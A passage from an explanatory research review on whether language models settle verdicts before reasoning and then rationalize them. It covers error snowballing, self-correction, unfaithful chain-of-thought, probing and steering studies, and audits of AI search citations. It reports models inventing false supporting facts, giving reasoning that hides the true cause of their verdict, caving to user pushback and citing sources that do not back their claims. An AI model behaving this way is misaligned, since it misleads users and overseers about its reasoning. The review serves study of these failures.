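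*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions where advice could change the answer. When the model couldn't see an earlier answer, a note recommending a wrong option without an argument turned 27.6% of correct answers into wrong ones, and a false argument turned 40.2%. When the model could see its earlier correct answer, these figures fell to 1.9% and 20.5%. Seeing an earlier answer also made wrong answers harder to correct. A note giving the right option corrected only 23.3% of them, though adding a sound argument raised this to 71.4%.

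This supports part of premise 3. Once a model has given a verdict, it is less likely to change it, whether the verdict is right or wrong. But both experiments measured whether the model kept its answer in a later turn, not whether it invented reasons for that answer within the same reply.

### Snowballing in newer models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment on long tasks in which researchers varied the number of mistakes in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made next, and larger models were also affected. But Qwen3 models with hidden reasoning switched on had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

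*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested whether one unsupported claim in a long answer made the next claim more likely to be unsupported. In the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported if the one before it was. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. Unsupported claims could cluster simply because a topic is difficult, but the pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims.

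The rising ratio makes larger models look worse than they are. After a supported claim, the chance that the next would be unsupported fell from 74% for the smallest model to 29% for the largest. Multiplying by the ratios gives a chance after an unsupported claim of roughly 80% for the smallest and 50% for the largest. Larger models were therefore still less likely to follow one unsupported claim with another, although an unsupported claim raised that chance more for them than for smaller models.

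Chakrabarti also adjusted the probabilities of a model's next words as it wrote, wherever its predictions diverged sharply from those of a stronger model. This removed 35–74% of later unsupported claims across six models, which shows that those errors were avoidable. It doesn't isolate the influence of the first error, because the intervention left that error in place and changed how the model wrote everything after it.

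*Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers into the conversation before asking seven open models difficult multiple-choice science questions. More than 75% of the wrong answers the models then chose were ones already in the conversation. With four options and one earlier wrong answer, chance would give about a third. The models also became more confident after seeing earlier answers, even incorrect ones.

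A model can give a wrong verdict when it could have given the right one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models, some trained to follow instructions and others base versions without that training. In 16–47% of the instruction-trained models' hallucinations, the correct answer still had a meaningful probability when the model committed to a wrong one, and this share rose with model size. In such cases, a later correction has at least something to draw on.

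### Reasons written for a known answer

Another way to study defence is to give a model the answer and ask it to supply the reasons. Developers often do this to create training data, because they have many questions with known answers but few with written solutions.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, an ICML 2026 study, gave models the correct answers to questions that require combining several facts, then compared each step of their explanations with reference reasoning. The explanations often failed to match, even on questions the model could answer correctly by itself. They left out key facts, followed faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps. Supplying the supporting evidence helped substantially on the HotpotQA/R4C benchmark, but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

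These results complicate the snowballing argument. Models also write faulty reasons for correct verdicts, so a false reason after a wrong verdict may just be a bad explanation rather than an effort to defend the verdict. A fair test would compare how often false claims follow right and wrong verdicts on equally difficult questions.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, looked for cases where a model kept a correct verdict but explained it wrongly. Their method, MATCHA, makes models answer before reasoning. It inserts distracting tokens into the question, or slightly alters the question's numerical representation inside the model, to find changes that disturb the reasoning but not the answer. Depending on the model, it succeeded on an average of 4–14% of questions with inserted tokens and 6–15% with altered representations.

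Some of the resulting explanations included a false step to reach the right answer, such as "20/3=5". Others reached a wrong answer after a correct verdict. In one problem, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answered 16, but the inserted tokens led it to count two extra balloons in its explanation and reach 18. It then wrote "Wait, hold on" and pointed out that the two numbers disagreed. MATCHA therefore shows that explanations can be inconsistent with verdicts, but this doesn't show that explanations defend them.

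Much of the search's effect came from making the questions harder to read. On grade-school word problems with Llama-3-8B, the search succeeded on 14.7% of questions, while inserting random tokens succeeded on 10.0%.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, compared reasoning written with and without the answer in view. Reverse chain-of-thought generation means giving a model a question and an answer and having it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. One of their measures, trajectory anchoring, asks how much the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token:

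$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(u_t - v_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the reasoning in tokens. For token $t$, $u_t$ is the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, given only the question and the reasoning so far, and $v_t$ is its uncertainty when also given the answer. A high value means the answer is influencing the text, even if the text never mentions it.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end backfired. With a strongly worded version of the instruction, the reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but trajectory anchoring rose by 10.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Having the model first write an outline that named each step without its result (for example, "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5") lowered trajectory anchoring by 29.8%.

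Not all of this anchoring is rationalization, since knowing the answer also makes the steps of a sound derivation easier to predict. But the result shows that putting a known answer after the reasoning does not make the reasoning independent of it.

Training on such text can also harm a model. Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on a competition mathematics test before training on ordinary answer-guided reasoning and 33.3 afterwards. When trained on a refined version of the outline method instead, it scored 44.2. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a lack of comparable mathematics in the training data, so the 11-point gap between the two methods is a better measure of how much anchoring hurt performance.

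### When models correct themselves

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models respond differently to the same mistake depending on whose text it appears in. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, "The answer is 3" appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

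$$1-\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without training in extended reasoning. At that rate, a model that recovered from 90% of users' mistakes would recover from only about 32% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was smaller, at 41.4%.

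In the 1 + 1 example, the model ended its reply without defending the answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With its hidden reasoning off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own text and from 86.8% when "Wait" followed them, so it could correct most of these errors but rarely did so without the prompt.

Tsui planted the mistakes, so the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. When he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and put them in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they could have caught. The design also can't separate the effect of whose text contains the mistake from the effect of where it appears, because the model always responds to a mistake in the user's message in a new turn.

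Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied mistakes that models had made themselves, such as answering "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City. They kept only wrong answers that conflicted with the same model's answers to separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters retracted 11–26% of these wrong answers, and 1.5–15% on a second set of questions, about the children of celebrities.

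Again, part of the problem was that the replies ended too soon. On the first set, Llama-3.1-8B stopped immediately after the name 74% of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. Adding the word made no difference on the celebrity questions.

Yang and Jia also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on unrelated questions. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at detecting mistakes but good at predicting retractions. Pushing the internal activity towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including correct ones, while pushing it towards "correct" nearly eliminated retractions. So when a model lets a mistake stand, its internal activity at that moment resembles its activity after a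 correct answer, even if it would reject the same claim in a separate conversation. It is therefore probably not covering up a mistake it has detected.

Training can make models more likely to correct or retract their errors. Tsui found that ordinary instruction-training data contains almost no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while data from reasoning models contains many. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Yang and Jia trained the same model to say whether each of its answers was correct. It then retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the first set of questions and 90% on the second. On the first set, however, about 22% of the answers it retracted were correct, up from 10%.

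Models trained for extended reasoning had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, which is consistent with the stability of the Qwen3 models with hidden reasoning on. But in the latitude experiment, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was still more likely to keep its first answer when that answer was visible.

If a model corrects itself only in the visible reply, as ChatGPT and Claude did with 2027, the wrong verdict stays at the top, and anyone who reads only the first line gets the wrong answer.

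## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning is written

Blaming the verdict-first format for errors assumes that reasoning written before the verdict determines it. If the model settles on a verdict before writing anything, the reasoning is a rationalization even when it comes first. Moving the verdict to the end would then make the response look more careful without making it more accurate.

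*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave an early reason to suspect that a model's answer is settled before its reasoning is written. It showed that the wording of a prompt could bias a model's answers without the source of the bias appearing in its step-by-step explanations. Written reasoning can therefore leave out a cause of the verdict, but finding out when the verdict was settled takes a different kind of test.

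### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer would change if it had to stop reasoning early. Later researchers call versions of this test forced answering or forced answer completion. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question normally, and the researchers save its reasoning.
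2. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, and also make a version with no reasoning at all.
3. At each cut, they make the model stop reasoning and give an answer at once.
4. They list these answers in order, which gives an answer trajectory.

Let $A_0$ be the answer with no reasoning, $A_i$ the answer after sentence $i$, and $A_n$ the answer after the full reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, define the last answer switch as

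$$t^* = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

and set $t^* = -1$ if the answer never changes. For example, suppose the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are B, B, A, B, D, D, D. The last switch is from $A_3$ to $A_4$, so $t^* = 3$. The answer settled with the fourth sentence, which is the test's estimate of the decision point, and the last two sentences changed nothing.

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model scored 82–96% on the science questions and only 28% on AQuA, so reasoning had much more room to improve its algebra score.

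However, changing an answer does not always improve it. Reasoning affected the answers more on LogiQA, a logic test, than on any other benchmark except AQuA, but it raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues ran the test on newer reasoning models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The models answered multiple-choice and numeric questions, wrote search queries, and chose which software tool to use for a request. Averaged over all the data, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

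The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | Answer never changed (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed (all models) | Share of reasoning after the last switch (Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 50–68% | 36% |
| Numeric answer | 19% | 8–31% | 43% |
| Search query | 54% | 54–88% | 65% |
| Tool selection | 98% | 87–99% | 41% |

The title's claim that models "decide early" fits tool selection, where the right tool may be obvious from the request, but not numeric questions, where Qwen3-4B's answer changed about four times out of five.

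The two averages also depend on how Datta and colleagues calculated them. If the four tasks are weighted equally, 43% of answers change rather than 32%, so the published figure probably gives more weight to tasks with more questions. The 760-token average seems to come from trajectories after the researchers had smoothed out brief flips, such as the single A in the example above. Without smoothing, the average is about 550 tokens.

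Still, models write a lot after their answers stop changing. On harder tests, including the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, 32–67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that half of a reasoning model's answers settled within the first 36% of its thinking. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when an answer had settled. Stopping Qwen3-4B at that point saved about 500 tokens per query and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

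### Answers that form along the way

A reasoning-first answer would be a rationalization from the start if it were settled before the reasoning began, but not if it were settled partway through.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, focused on cases where reasoning clearly mattered by excluding questions that a model answered correctly without it. They then measured the model's confidence after each sentence of reasoning. A single sentence usually accounted for most of the change. When gpt-oss-20b solved competition mathematics problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

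This decisive sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. Before it, gpt-oss-20b often favoured a different answer with high confidence and then dropped it. Because of how Scalena and colleagues chose their cases, the study can't show how often reasoning matters. But when it does, the answer seems to settle partway through.

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, provide further evidence that the answer is not fixed at the start. They gave models logic puzzles with several valid solutions. In each puzzle, the models had to match five entities with five values, given a list of facts that ruled out some matches, and could return any valid solution.

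Hou and Tang took one valid response to each of 24 puzzles per model, cut its reasoning at 10% intervals from 10% to 90%, and had the model continue from each cut 16 times. They define commitment as the share of these continuations that end in the original solution. They also noted where the reasoning first tried out a match instead of deducing it, as in "Suppose E4 = V2".

| Model | Point where median commitment reached 90% (4 solutions) | Point where median commitment reached 90% (6 solutions) | Rise in commitment around the first trial match |
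|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 50% of the reasoning | 70% | 18 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 80% | 11 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 70% | 44 points |

So commitment built up over much of the reasoning, with a jump when the model first tried something out. Unlike forced answering, which shows the answer a model would give if it had to stop, repeated continuations show which answer its reasoning is heading toward.

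Having several valid solutions also helps, because if a question has only one right answer, the continuations might agree just because each reaches it, even if the model had settled on nothing at the cut. But a model choosing between equally good solutions may settle later than it would on an ordinary question. The analysis was also exploratory and small.

The models needed the written reasoning to solve these puzzles at all. When Hou and Tang made four models answer immediately, the share of valid answers fell by 57–86 percentage points. (Part of the drop may come from other changes, since the researchers also supplied the start of the answer line and limited its length.)

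### Predicting an answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tried to read a model's answer from its internal activity before it started to reason. They trained probes on five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They scored the probes by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

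The probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69–0.88 on logical deduction, the task where reasoning generally helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy there from 65% to 90%, so the model evidently did much of its problem-solving as it wrote.

Cox and colleagues then pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer while the models reasoned. The models often changed their verdicts, and sometimes invented facts to support them. One gave "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" as a reason for calling a sentence about Messi plausible. In other cases the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. This is good evidence that a model's internal leaning towards an answer can shape its reasoning before the verdict.

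The written reasoning can still override an early lean, though. On questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning was written. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version that contained a mistake, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

Predicting an answer also doesn't show that the model has already worked it out. Before the models had generated anything, Hou and Tang correctly predicted each model's most common solution on 63–69% of new puzzle presentations, using a rule that fills in the most constrained entity first. Similarly, if a person always searches a house from the top floor down, we can predict which floor they will search next even though they haven't searched it yet.

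Another problem is that a probe used in the middle of the reasoning may detect the next word instead of the final answer. Just before a model writes a word, its internal activity has to contain what it needs to produce that word.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the next candidate from the final answer by probing Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the next candidate 96.6% of the time. Another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. But when the researchers tested Qwen3-8B with its hidden reasoning on, using different questions and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to identify than the next candidate. They could not tell which of these changes reversed the result.

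*Why2Speak* (2026) provides another counterexample. Through the first three-quarters of a model's reasoning, probes of its internal activity scored 0.64–0.68 at predicting its decision, no better than a classifier that saw only the text. The probes reached 0.976 at the end, but by then the internal activity may only reflect a conclusion the model has already written down.

### What an unchanged answer means

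An answer may stay the same because the question was easy. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tracked the models' answers with probes and forced answering, and had another AI model identify when the written reasoning revealed an answer.

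On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers identified the final answer far earlier than the AI reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The difference was larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for gpt-oss-120b.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's responses show the contrast. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although a probe had predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached about 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2. The model then identified the difference between the versions and corrected its answer, so stopping it when the probe first became confident would have produced the wrong answer.

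DeepSeek-R1 also reconsidered its answers about twice as often, per step, when the probe was not highly confident throughout as when it was. If the reconsidering were only for show, there would be no obvious reason for it to vary with the probe's confidence.

Difficulty doesn't explain every unchanged answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's immediate answer matched its usual answer after reasoning on 67% of forecasting questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning may not help much when the model lacks the information that would settle the question.

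An unchanged answer also does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a conclusion can still describe it faithfully. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), answers mostly stayed the same when the model's initial belief was strong, but unfaithful reasoning was more likely when that belief was weak.

Text written after the decision point may still check the answer, just as adding up a bill a second time is a useful check even when the total stays the same. The last change of answer can be identified only in hindsight, so a trajectory looks the same whether the model really checked its answer and kept it or never questioned it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the later text would have caught an error.

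Evidence on this is mixed. Scalena and colleagues randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems, either up to the decisive sentence or after it:

| Share of numbers changed | Answer stayed the same (changes up to the decisive sentence) | Answer stayed the same (changes after it) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The researchers conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they deleted the later text when they changed the earlier numbers, so the model had no chance to recover. The later text did have some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers, though some of those changes may only have affected a restatement of the result.

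Later checks often fail when the answer is wrong. In *Concise-9B*, about 59% of the thinking in traces that ended with a wrong answer came after that answer had settled, slightly less than the 65–67% for correct ones. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions about images. The correct option was slightly ahead on average before any reasoning, but the wrong option led after a quarter of the reasoning and stayed ahead until the end. In these cases the early reasoning led to the error, so the model was not defending a wrong verdict it had started with. But the study included only questions the model got wrong, so it left out every case where later reasoning fixed a mistake.

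### Opposite questions with the same verdict

A model can reason before giving its verdict and still argue for the verdict it was already inclined to give. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before a yes or no. Answering yes to both questions, or no to both, is a contradiction.

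They collected ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of comparison leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

One example compares the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly about hemispheres and answered no in 198 of 200 responses. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200. In one of those responses, it argued that "south of" was not meaningful for places so far apart.

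GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with it. Some of that improvement came from the model declining to answer. With a small thinking budget, it gave at least one "unknown" response to 27% of the questions. With a much larger budget, this fell to 6.5%, and the rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly.

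These contradictions don't prove that the verdict came first. Rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model could then reach its verdict by reasoning from a wrong fact. In the median model, 52% of unfaithful pairs kept the same argument but gave inconsistent facts, such as different release dates for the same film. Differences in recall can't explain another 18%, in which the argument changed but the facts didn't. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the models' lean toward one answer in their internal activity before the reasoning began.

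The 2026 conference version of the study rechecked three models with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and the rates changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. This supports the grading, but the results are still for models from 2024 and 2025.

The benchmark *DERELAB* (2026) found a related tendency in newer open models. It gave them a conclusion followed by new information, then asked whether the conclusion still held and how the information affected it. One model usually still answered yes when the information weakened the conclusion. It was also less likely to identify the weakening after answering yes than when it was asked about the effect first.

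### Answers shown last but fixed first

Researchers have to infer when an answer settled in an autoregressive model, but they can see when each visible word becomes permanent in a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanks in any order. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of model to study responses that display the reasoning first and the answer last. The study kept that display order fixed and changed which positions the model could fill, whereas Yu and colleagues had changed the display order that the prompt requested.

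A token is committed at the step after which it stays visible and the model never blanks it out again. Let $t^*$ now stand for the median step at which the answer's tokens commit, and $\tau$ for the median step at which the reasoning's tokens commit, both as fractions of the whole process. The order gap is

$$g = t^* - \tau$$

and a response is answer-first if $g$ is negative. Backfill is the share of the reasoning that commits after the answer.

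When LLaDA-8B had room for 512 tokens on competition mathematics problems, 73.9% of its responses were answer-first. The model typically fixed the answer 23% of the way through the process and the reasoning above it at around 50%. A reader would see a derivation leading to a result, but 77% of the reasoning was backfill, written after the answer was fixed.

Making LLaDA-8B fill in text roughly from left to right raised its accuracy by 8.1 percentage points. With room for 1,024 tokens, the gain nearly disappeared, and the rate of backfill, where the model fills in the answer before the reasoning, was only 2% even without this restriction. On grade-school problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%, so asking for reasoning can make a model fill in the answer first more often, though the finished text doesn't show this order.

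To test whether the early answer itself caused errors, Yeom and colleagues turned 640 grade-school problems into multiple-choice questions. They reserved one position for the answer letter and blocked the model from filling it until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they blocked a reasoning token that the model would otherwise have filled in at about the same time as the answer.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
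|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped more than delaying a reasoning token in all three models. This is strong evidence that committing early can cause errors, because the displayed order and the length of the delay were the same in both cases. But reserving a position for the answer made the models commit unusually early. Dream-7B committed to its answer within the first 1% of the process, compared with 42% on ordinary mathematics problems, so the size of the gain may not carry over to free-form answers.

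A diffusion model's early answer may be more than a guess, because the model processes the whole question at every step and may do considerable work before any readable reasoning appears. Delaying answers further did not steadily improve accuracy, and generating text from left to right gave no measurable benefit on two programming tests.

### Private reasoning and a public verdict

If a model settles its answer during hidden reasoning, the verdict's position in the visible reply doesn't affect the verdict itself. Moving the verdict below the visible reasons wouldn't correct an error, because the model would still write those reasons after deciding. Readers also can't tell from the order whether the reasons accurately summarise the hidden reasoning.

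Hidden reasoning also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is based on the evidence. A model that treats a question as simple recall may settle on an answer immediately and then write hundreds of tokens of reasoning without seriously reconsidering it.

A model can also reason privately to the correct answer and then display a wrong one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B responded when users pushed back against its correct answers. In about half of the cases where the displayed answer first changed to a wrong one, the reasoning behind that reply was still correct. With hidden reasoning off, this happened in only 13–15% of cases, but the model gave in more often overall. These rates probably don't apply to ordinary first replies, where the user hasn't pushed back.

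Outsiders can't easily run these tests on the leading closed models, because forced answering requires access to the full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from a point partway through it. Developers such as Anthropic show only summaries. Most of the trajectory experiments therefore used open models, and they tested exam questions and puzzles rather than answers with citations. A developer could apply the same method to a system that answers from retrieved sources by checking whether the forced answer changes once the hidden reasoning reaches the passage that contradicts that answer.

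## How often conclusions and cited sources disagree

Premise 4 is about answers whose conclusions contradict the sources they cite. Audits of AI search products cover a broader set of faults, and their best-known figures range from 11% to more than 50%. Much of that variation arises because the auditors counted different faults, so the kinds of mismatch need separate names.

### Kinds of mismatch

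Most of the examples below come from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an audit of about 98,000 claims.

| Mismatch | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Headline against body | The verdict and a later statement in the same answer can't both be true | An answer denies that 2027 is next year, then counts forward from 2026 to 2027 |
| Contradicted claim | A cited source says the claim is false | The answer says the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but a cited page says it will loop around without entering orbit |
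| Unsupported claim | No cited source establishes or denies the claim | The answer says AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival, but the cited pages name only other sellers |
| Overstated claim | A cited source supports only a weaker or less specific claim | The answer says the 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m., but the cited page gives that time for the 2025 ceremony |
| Hidden disagreement | Cited sources conflict, and the answer gives one side as settled | The answer dates the film *Good Grief* to 2024, while one cited page says 2023 and another says 2024 |

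A reader who never opens the links can notice only a conflict between the headline and the body. Auditors can also miss overstated claims. Xu and colleagues labelled the Oscars claim "vague" and counted it as consistent with its sources, although the cited page was about a different year.

Claims of absence, like the one about Yo-Yo Ma, need particular care. A complete list of inductees without his name would have supported the claim, but his absence from a page covering only some inductees would neither support nor contradict it.

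### Why unsupported claims need their own count

A claim that its cited sources don't support may still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, in which case only the links are wrong. An unsupported verdict also doesn't show that the model overrode something it had read, as critics of verdict-first answers allege.

The two labels also require different evidence. A judge must find a conflicting passage to call a claim contradicted, but can call it unsupported after finding no passage that supports it. Paywalls, failed downloads and skipped pages can therefore add to the unsupported count.

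Xu and colleagues describe 11.0% of claims as "unsupported by the cited pages", but that figure combines unsupported claims, contradicted claims and claims on which the sources disagree. Contradicted claims make up 2.7% of all claims, so reporting the 11.0% as contradictions would overstate their frequency about fourfold.

### The audit of 98,020 claims

Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google, using a fresh browser profile each time. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited. They then used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning model for two steps:

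1. **Extraction.** The model split each overview into claims that state one fact and make sense alone. It left out opinions, advice and repetitions. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft became 13 claims, such as "The 2026 NFL Draft will be broadcast on ABC."
2. **Verification.** The model received the claims, the passages that Google's links pointed to, and the full text of every cited page that the researchers could retrieve. It gave each claim one of five labels.

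| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A source directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | A source supports it in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited sources conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A source contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No source mentions the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Omission was the main failure, about 2.6 times as common as contradiction.

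Two human annotators checked both steps. They found only 24 faulty claims among the 1,379 extracted, but the model had missed another 273 facts. In the NFL example, the model's 13 claims leave out that ESPN will broadcast the draft, even though the overview lists ESPN first among the broadcasters.

The annotators reviewed 20 claims with each label and agreed with the model on 98 of 100, including all 20 contradictions. This is good evidence that the contradictions the model flagged were real, but weaker evidence about those it missed, because the annotators reviewed only 40 of the 87,204 claims it had accepted. If 1% of the accepted claims were actually contradicted, the number of contradictions would rise by a third.

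Correcting other errors would lower the rates. The researchers did not retrieve pages from social-media and video sites, which Google often cites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11.0% rate would fall to about 5.3%. This correction matters less for contradictions, because a claim backed by a Facebook post would still conflict with another cited page. The claim would move from "incorrect" to "ambiguous".

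Only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category were supported, mainly because Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data and the crawler often saved the cited pages hours or days later. By then the numbers had changed, so the model marked accurate claims as omitted or incorrect. The 2.7% therefore includes some accurate claims that were wrongly marked.

A small share of claims can still affect many answers. There were 2,609 contradicted claims in 7,491 overviews, so at most 35% of overviews contained one. The true share is probably lower because bad overviews probably contain several, but Xu and colleagues don't report it. They do report that 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim and 2.7% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

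### The Oumi analysis and Google's reply

The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews with SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of difficult factual questions with known answers. According to the Miami Herald article, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning the linked pages did not fully support them, reportedly rose from 37% to 56%.

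The second pair of figures needs correcting because Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), shows that they are shares of all overviews, not just the correct ones. They cover the 158 queries for which Oumi obtained usable overviews and citations in both rounds. Among correct overviews, the ungrounded share rose from about 42% to about 60%. With so few queries, the size of the rise is uncertain, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

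Oumi assessed a larger sample of 1,609 queries for Gemini 3 alone:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the sources supported each claim. The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims.

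An overview counts as "ungrounded" if it contains one unsupported claim, even if that claim is a side detail and the sources fully support the answer to the question. HallOumi++ can also give more specific labels, such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "lie", but Oumi published only the split between supported and unsupported, so its figures don't show how many claims the sources contradicted. Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result, since the post promotes its platform for building similar models.

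Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and that its questions don't reflect what people search for. It prefers a smaller version of the benchmark with checked answers. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other.

Errors in the answer key could distort the 85% and 91% figures. They would barely affect the support figures, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the cited text, not the key. Google's point about realistic searches is stronger. SimpleQA questions are hard by design, and the real trending queries that Xu and colleagues used produced far fewer unsupported claims. But trending queries aren't typical either, as just over half were about sport.

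In Google's own published tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked without the search engine. The company said AI Overviews were more accurate because they draw on search results.

### Why audits of one product differ

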